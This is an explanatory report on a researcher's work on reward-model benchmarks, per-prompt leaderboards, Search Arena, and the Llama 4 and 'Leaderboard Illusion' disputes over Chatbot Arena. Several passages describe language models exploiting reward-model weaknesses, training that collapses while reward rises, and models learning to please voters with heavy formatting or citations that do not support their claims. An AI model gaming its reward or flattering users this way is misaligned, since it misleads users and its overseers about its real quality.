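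Only the top four versions have confidence intervals entirely above the original model's. Training with the bottom four reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. Larger reward models did not always give better results, since the one with 340 billion parameters came last.

Accuracy on human votes best predicted the final ranking, with a reported correlation of 77%. The correlation rose to 80% when the team judged reward models by their weaker categories instead of their average, probably because a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

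The two rank correlations predicted almost nothing. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the 20 models in nearly the same order as the voters did, with a Spearman correlation of 95%, but had the lowest accuracy of the nine on individual votes. A reward model can learn to recognize strong models by their general style, but that doesn't help in training, where it has to choose between answers from the same model. Separability and agreement with confidence, which Li's team had found useful for comparing benchmarks, predicted less than plain accuracy.

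The five tests with checkable answers were also weaker predictors than accuracy on human votes, and mathematics was the most useful of them. But their correlations did not fall when the team applied style control to the final ranking, while those for the human votes fell slightly.

Reward models that scored higher on the older RewardBench, until then the standard test, tended to produce worse language models. But the team had deliberately picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so it could still be useful for separating good reward models from bad ones, even if it couldn't rank the best.

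The evidence for PPE's own success is also thin. With nine data points, a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. Much of the correlation comes from Nexusflow's two Athene reward models. Across all nine models, the accuracy figures in the table correlate at about 0.71 with the Arena scores, but this drops to about 0.28 without the Athene models. The voting was blind, so there is no reason to doubt that the Athene models did well, but there is little evidence that PPE can rank the other seven.

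Frick and colleagues claimed their result only for one base model and one training method, DPO. The method matters because DPO works from a fixed set of answers, whereas under PPO, which the team had used for Athene, the language model keeps producing new answers and has more chances to find ones that the reward model overrates. The metrics based on best-of-K curves might be more useful with PPO.

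### What later benchmarks found

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also tested reward models with PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts come from unreleased conversations with chatbots. PPE's questions with checkable answers come from benchmarks that developers also use to test finished language models, which makes it harder to tell whether PPE scores predict those models' performance or only reflect the shared questions.

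Scores on RewardBench 2 closely matched how well reward models picked the best of several answers, and were a helpful guide to PPO training. But results could get much worse when the reward model and the language model came from different families, so Malik and colleagues advised against simply taking the reward model with the highest score. This may also have affected the PPE experiment, where three of the bottom four reward models weren't built on Llama, but neither was InternLM2-7B-Reward, which came third.

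In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a clearer failure when they compared two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. The two scored 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's human votes and were within a point of each other on RewardBench 2. When the team used them to train the same language model, its quality improved steadily with one but collapsed with the other, even as the reward kept rising. The reward model behind the collapse had often chosen the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's bullet points. This was true of 62.4% of its correct choices on PPE's votes, against 36.9% for the other. The exact values of these last two percentages, but not the difference in training results, depend on the judgment of Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and did the grading.

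PPE's human votes also no longer work for distinguishing strong models from weaker ones. In the same comparison, Gemini 3 Pro matched 62.7% of the votes and GPT-5 in its thinking mode matched 64.7%, both below the 66.6% that Athene-RM-70B reached in 2024. Better reasoning evidently does little to help a model predict what a particular voter liked.

One problem is that accuracy counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in reinforcement learning and some even help. Versions of accuracy that allow for this usually predicted training results better, but the correlation was still sometimes weak. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard score. In its experiments, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model made the language model's answers longer, while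 their length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. PPE is still useful for rejecting poor reward models with little compute, but a team choosing between good ones has to train with them.

### A ranking for every prompt

Li is the second author of *Chatbot Arena Estimate* (Spangher et al., 2025), which describes a Google framework that combines results from many benchmarks into a "Goodness" score for accuracy and a "Fastness" score for speed or cost. The framework's results correlated more closely with Chatbot Arena's ratings than scores did on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test.

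An overall score is not much help in finding the best model for a particular task. Questions about SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts. A stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect close to a million votes in total to rank models on SQL alone. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, avoided this by training a language model to read a prompt and predict the full ranking of models for it. Li is one of six authors who contributed equally.

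For a prompt z, the model gives every competitor a Bradley-Terry score θ(z), and the chance that model B beats model A is:

P(B beats A on z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θB(z) − θA(z)))

The scores depend on the prompt but otherwise work as they do in the ordinary ranking. If B scores 0.5 higher than A on a request for a story, B has a 62% chance of winning the vote. On a mathematics problem, B might score 1 lower than A and have a 27% chance.

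To build the predictor, the team took small open models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and replaced each one's final layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that produces a score for each of 130 language models. They then trained the network on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to predict the voters' choices. Unlike a reward model, which has to read an answer to score it, Prompt-to-Leaderboard reads only the prompt, so it can rank all 130 models before any of them has answered.

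One version also used votes for "both are bad". It added an imaginary bad model with a fixed score of zero, and the lower two real models scored, the more likely voters were to call both bad. A score therefore gave some indication of whether a model was good enough for the prompt, as well as whether it was better than its rivals.

Frick and colleagues tested the predictions on 41,507 votes held out of training. The ordinary ranking did somewhat better than a coin toss, and the best version of Prompt-to-Leaderboard beat the ordinary ranking by several times that margin. Predictions improved with larger networks and more votes. Combining the predictions for 100 to 250 prompts produced a ranking for a whole category that was close to the one from actual votes. The 7-billion-parameter version rated OpenAI's o1-mini much higher than GPT-4o at arithmetic but much lower at writing a suspenseful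 horror story.

The obvious use of rankings for single prompts is a router, which sends each prompt to the model most likely to answer it well. From 19 to 27 January 2025, the team entered four routers on Chatbot Arena as ordinary models. Each could choose among 34 models, and together they took part in 8,616 comparisons. The best router took first place with a score of 1389, 25 points ahead of Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest single model it could choose. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. The lead grew to 51 points when the router and Gemini were each scored on their worst category, because a router can avoid a model's weak subjects. The largest router, for instance, sent many mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and creative ones to Gemini.

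All four routers beat Gemini-exp-1206. The router with 1.5 billion parameters did best, ahead of two larger ones, and the team's only explanation for this was chance.

The team also worked out the best way to route prompts among models under a limit on average cost. This may mean splitting prompts of the same kind between an expensive model and a cheap one, in the proportions that give the highest win rate within the budget. On Chatbot Arena, a router built this way did better than individual models of similar cost.

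The routers had an advantage on Chatbot Arena because they had learned from its users' votes. The team therefore also tested them on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter router scored 59.3 there, higher than any single model it could choose from, so learning from votes had also helped it find correct answers.

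## From LMArena to xAI, 2025 and 2026

Prompt-to-Leaderboard trained a new model on votes that people had cast to test other models. Li argued for this kind of exchange in the doctoral application, from around the end of 2024. Li described evaluation and training as a loop in which better tests help developers improve their models, and what developers learn in training helps them design better tests. Li wanted the cycle to run as a single process, from collecting users' feedback to releasing the next model, and thought that closing the gap between testing and training could "revolutionize AI".

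Li wanted this for the sake of reliability. The application compares AI to the car, which society could adopt only once engines were reliable. Apart from a mention of safety research with LMSYS-Chat-1M, it has little on safety and nothing on catastrophic risk or governance. It appears to be Li's only published statement of this kind, but Li wrote it to get into a doctoral program, so these omissions are weak evidence of Li's views on those subjects.

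The application also leaves out the main danger of such a loop, which is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target (Goodhart's law). This danger led to two public disputes about Chatbot Arena in April 2025.

### The project becomes a company

Angelopoulos, Chiang and Stoica founded a company, LMArena, around Chatbot Arena. It was incorporated in April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. LMArena later announced $100 million in seed funding to expand what had been the project of "a handful of PhD students and undergrads". Li was not a founder, and there is no sign that Li took part in the company's decisions about testing and ranking.

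LMArena expected AI companies to want neutral evaluation services, so the developers it ranked were also its likely customers. It already gave them some of the data from their models' battles to help them improve those models, much as Li's loop would require.

The company now calls itself Arena, and people outside the field use its ranking too. *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), by the Japanese bank MUFG, relies on it to list the leading models of each year since 2023.

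### Search Arena

Li also worked on a version of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web and cite their sources, and is fourth of eleven authors on the paper about it, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, visitors to a new tab on the site cast 12,652 votes on 13 of these models. To see which features of an answer were associated with winning, the team added them to the Bradley-Terry model, as Li had done for style control.

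Users preferred longer answers and answers with more citations. To find out whether the content of the citations mattered, the team had a language model check whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim beside it. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.285, almost the same as the 0.273 for irrelevant citations. If two answers are otherwise equal, one extra unit of either kind gives an answer about a 57% chance of winning.

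Few users probably open the links before they vote. The analysis shows only a correlation, as the team acknowledged, and a thorough answer may contain more citations, whether or not they support its claims. Still, training a model on these votes could easily teach it to add citations that don't support what it says.

The team also asked three experts to judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the original Chatbot Arena paper, experts and users agreed 73% to 83% of the time. Miroyan and colleagues expected some disagreement, because only the person who typed a question knows what they wanted from it.

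### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the model they tried didn't seem better than others ranked below it. Meta had entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version tuned for conversation, but released a different one.

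LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the entry's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the entry's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, gives the example of a user who asked what time it was and got bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer.

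LMArena then ranked the version that Meta had released. It placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were already old, and a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* gave its rank as 32nd. The two versions of the model were therefore about 30 places apart, which is strong evidence of how much tuning for voters can raise a model's rank.

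Meta said that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But readers of the ranking were not told that the result didn't apply to the model they could download. In the statement that Willison reproduced, LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised new rules.

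Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a developer that tests a model before release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test it again. A developer can still tune a model for votes, as long as it releases that same model.

### Private tests and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

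The second dispute began at the end of the month with *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of two million battles by researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. The study grew out of Cohere's suspicion that Chatbot Arena was showing one of the company's models too rarely.

The paper's main criticism was that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4 came out. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average, by chance.

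In its reply, Arena said that this luck soon disappears, because people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes are not biased in the model's favour. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning just under 52% of battles. It also said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could use it. Cohere itself had tested nine models before release since January, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI.

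The researchers had also entered the same model more than once and got scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena objected that the margins of error, roughly 20 to 27 points, overlapped. They did, but a company that enters many versions and keeps the best score benefits from random differences of this size.

Private testing also gives a company a different advantage, which new votes can't remove. If the 27 versions really differ, the company learns which one voters like best, and later voters will probably like it too. Arena considers this a good thing because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. After Llama 4, though, it was hard to assume that the version voters liked best was also the most capable.

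The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. The paper estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, and that the site showed models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta far more often than others. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not 8.8%, which it took to be the paper's claim. The paper's figures for open models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number, with 29.7% for models whose weights anyone can download and 8.9% for fully open-source ones.

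In one of the paper's experiments, raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on Li's benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Arena replied that results on a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by an LLM judge are not evidence about a ranking based on human votes. Training on this data seems likely to give some advantage on Chatbot Arena itself, though probably not of exactly the same size, because Li's team designed Arena-Hard to predict that ranking and reported a very high correlation with it.

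Arena accepted some of the paper's five recommendations in part.

| Recommendation | Arena's response in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Publish scores only for models that are publicly available |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, but a score is "provisional" until 2,000 new votes come in if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel |
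| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No commitment to equal rates |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Continue to show the best models more often |
| List all the models that the site has removed | Mark retired models clearly |

The paper found that 205 of 243 public models had dropped out of the battles, but the official list of retired models had only 47. Arena has since become more open about its methods. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), it has logged every change to the ranking method since July 2025. But the 2025 plan still allowed the central practice, in which a company tests many versions of a model and releases the one that voters prefer.

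### Li's move to xAI

A March 2025 copy of Li's CV still lists Berkeley and Nexusflow as current posts. By 18 November, Li's home page listed the Science of RL (reinforcement learning) team at xAI and self-reported roles on Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1. Grok 4 was already third on Chatbot Arena in July, so if Li worked on it before its release, Li moved to xAI between March and July.

Grok 4.1 came out on 17 November 2025, and its training had a lot in common with Li's earlier research. In the announcement, which OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1* reproduces, xAI said it had used the reinforcement learning system built for Grok 4 to improve the new model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. A program can't check these qualities the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so xAI used advanced reasoning models as reward models.

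The training also used users' preferences in real conversations. The post-training team had about a dozen people and used roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning at this stage as Grok 4 had. It isn't clear whether Li's team was part of this group or worked alongside it. Li had studied the problem xAI faced here, which is how well reward models and LLM judges match human preferences, but that doesn't show that Li designed xAI's solution.

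At launch, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering took first place on Chatbot Arena with 1483 points, and the version that answers directly came second with 1465, according to Kumar's *What Makes Grok 4.1 Three Times More Accurate Than Its Predecessor*. An 18-point lead means winning about 53% of direct comparisons, so voters only slightly preferred the version with extra reasoning. By July 2026, no Grok model was in the top five of MUFG's list, and four of the five were versions of Claude.

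### Serving users or pleasing them

A first place like this can mean that a model is useful to people or that it has been trained to please them. LMArena takes the first view, arguing that preferences are subjective and varied, that everyone should be able to influence how AI develops, and that it is good for developers to optimise their models for what millions of people prefer. This argument is convincing for tone or the quality of a story, because users are the best judges of what they like.

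Surge AI takes the second view, arguing that voters reward answers that merely look competent. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer made up a detail about what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells more careful human judgments. Its figure is also nearly twice the highest rate of disagreement between users and experts in the Chatbot Arena paper. The finding on irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* is better evidence for the same concern because it comes from the project's own researchers, although their sample of about 800 conversations was not much larger than Surge's.

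Votes are least reliable on facts that a user can't check at a glance, so a model's accuracy on them depends largely on whether something else in the training rewards it. Reward models that reason could do this by checking claims that voters overlook, although they can also be swayed by formatting. Kumar reports that Grok 4.1's rate of false statements on real requests for information fell from 12.09% to 4.22%, so by this measure the attention to style and personality did not make it less accurate. The rate wouldn't show whether a model flatters users or agrees with them too readily without stating anything false.

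### Li's current role

The latest evidence that Li works at xAI is the home page from November 2025, and the company has changed a lot since then. SpaceX bought it in February 2026. A month later, Elon Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on Grok had left since the purchase, some by choice and others through layoffs or firings. All of xAI's co-founders except Musk had also left.

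*华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭*, a Chinese article published by 字母榜 in June 2026, names seven engineers who had stayed. Li is not among them, but the article lists them only as examples, so Li may have stayed too. No public source from 2026 confirms where Li works now.
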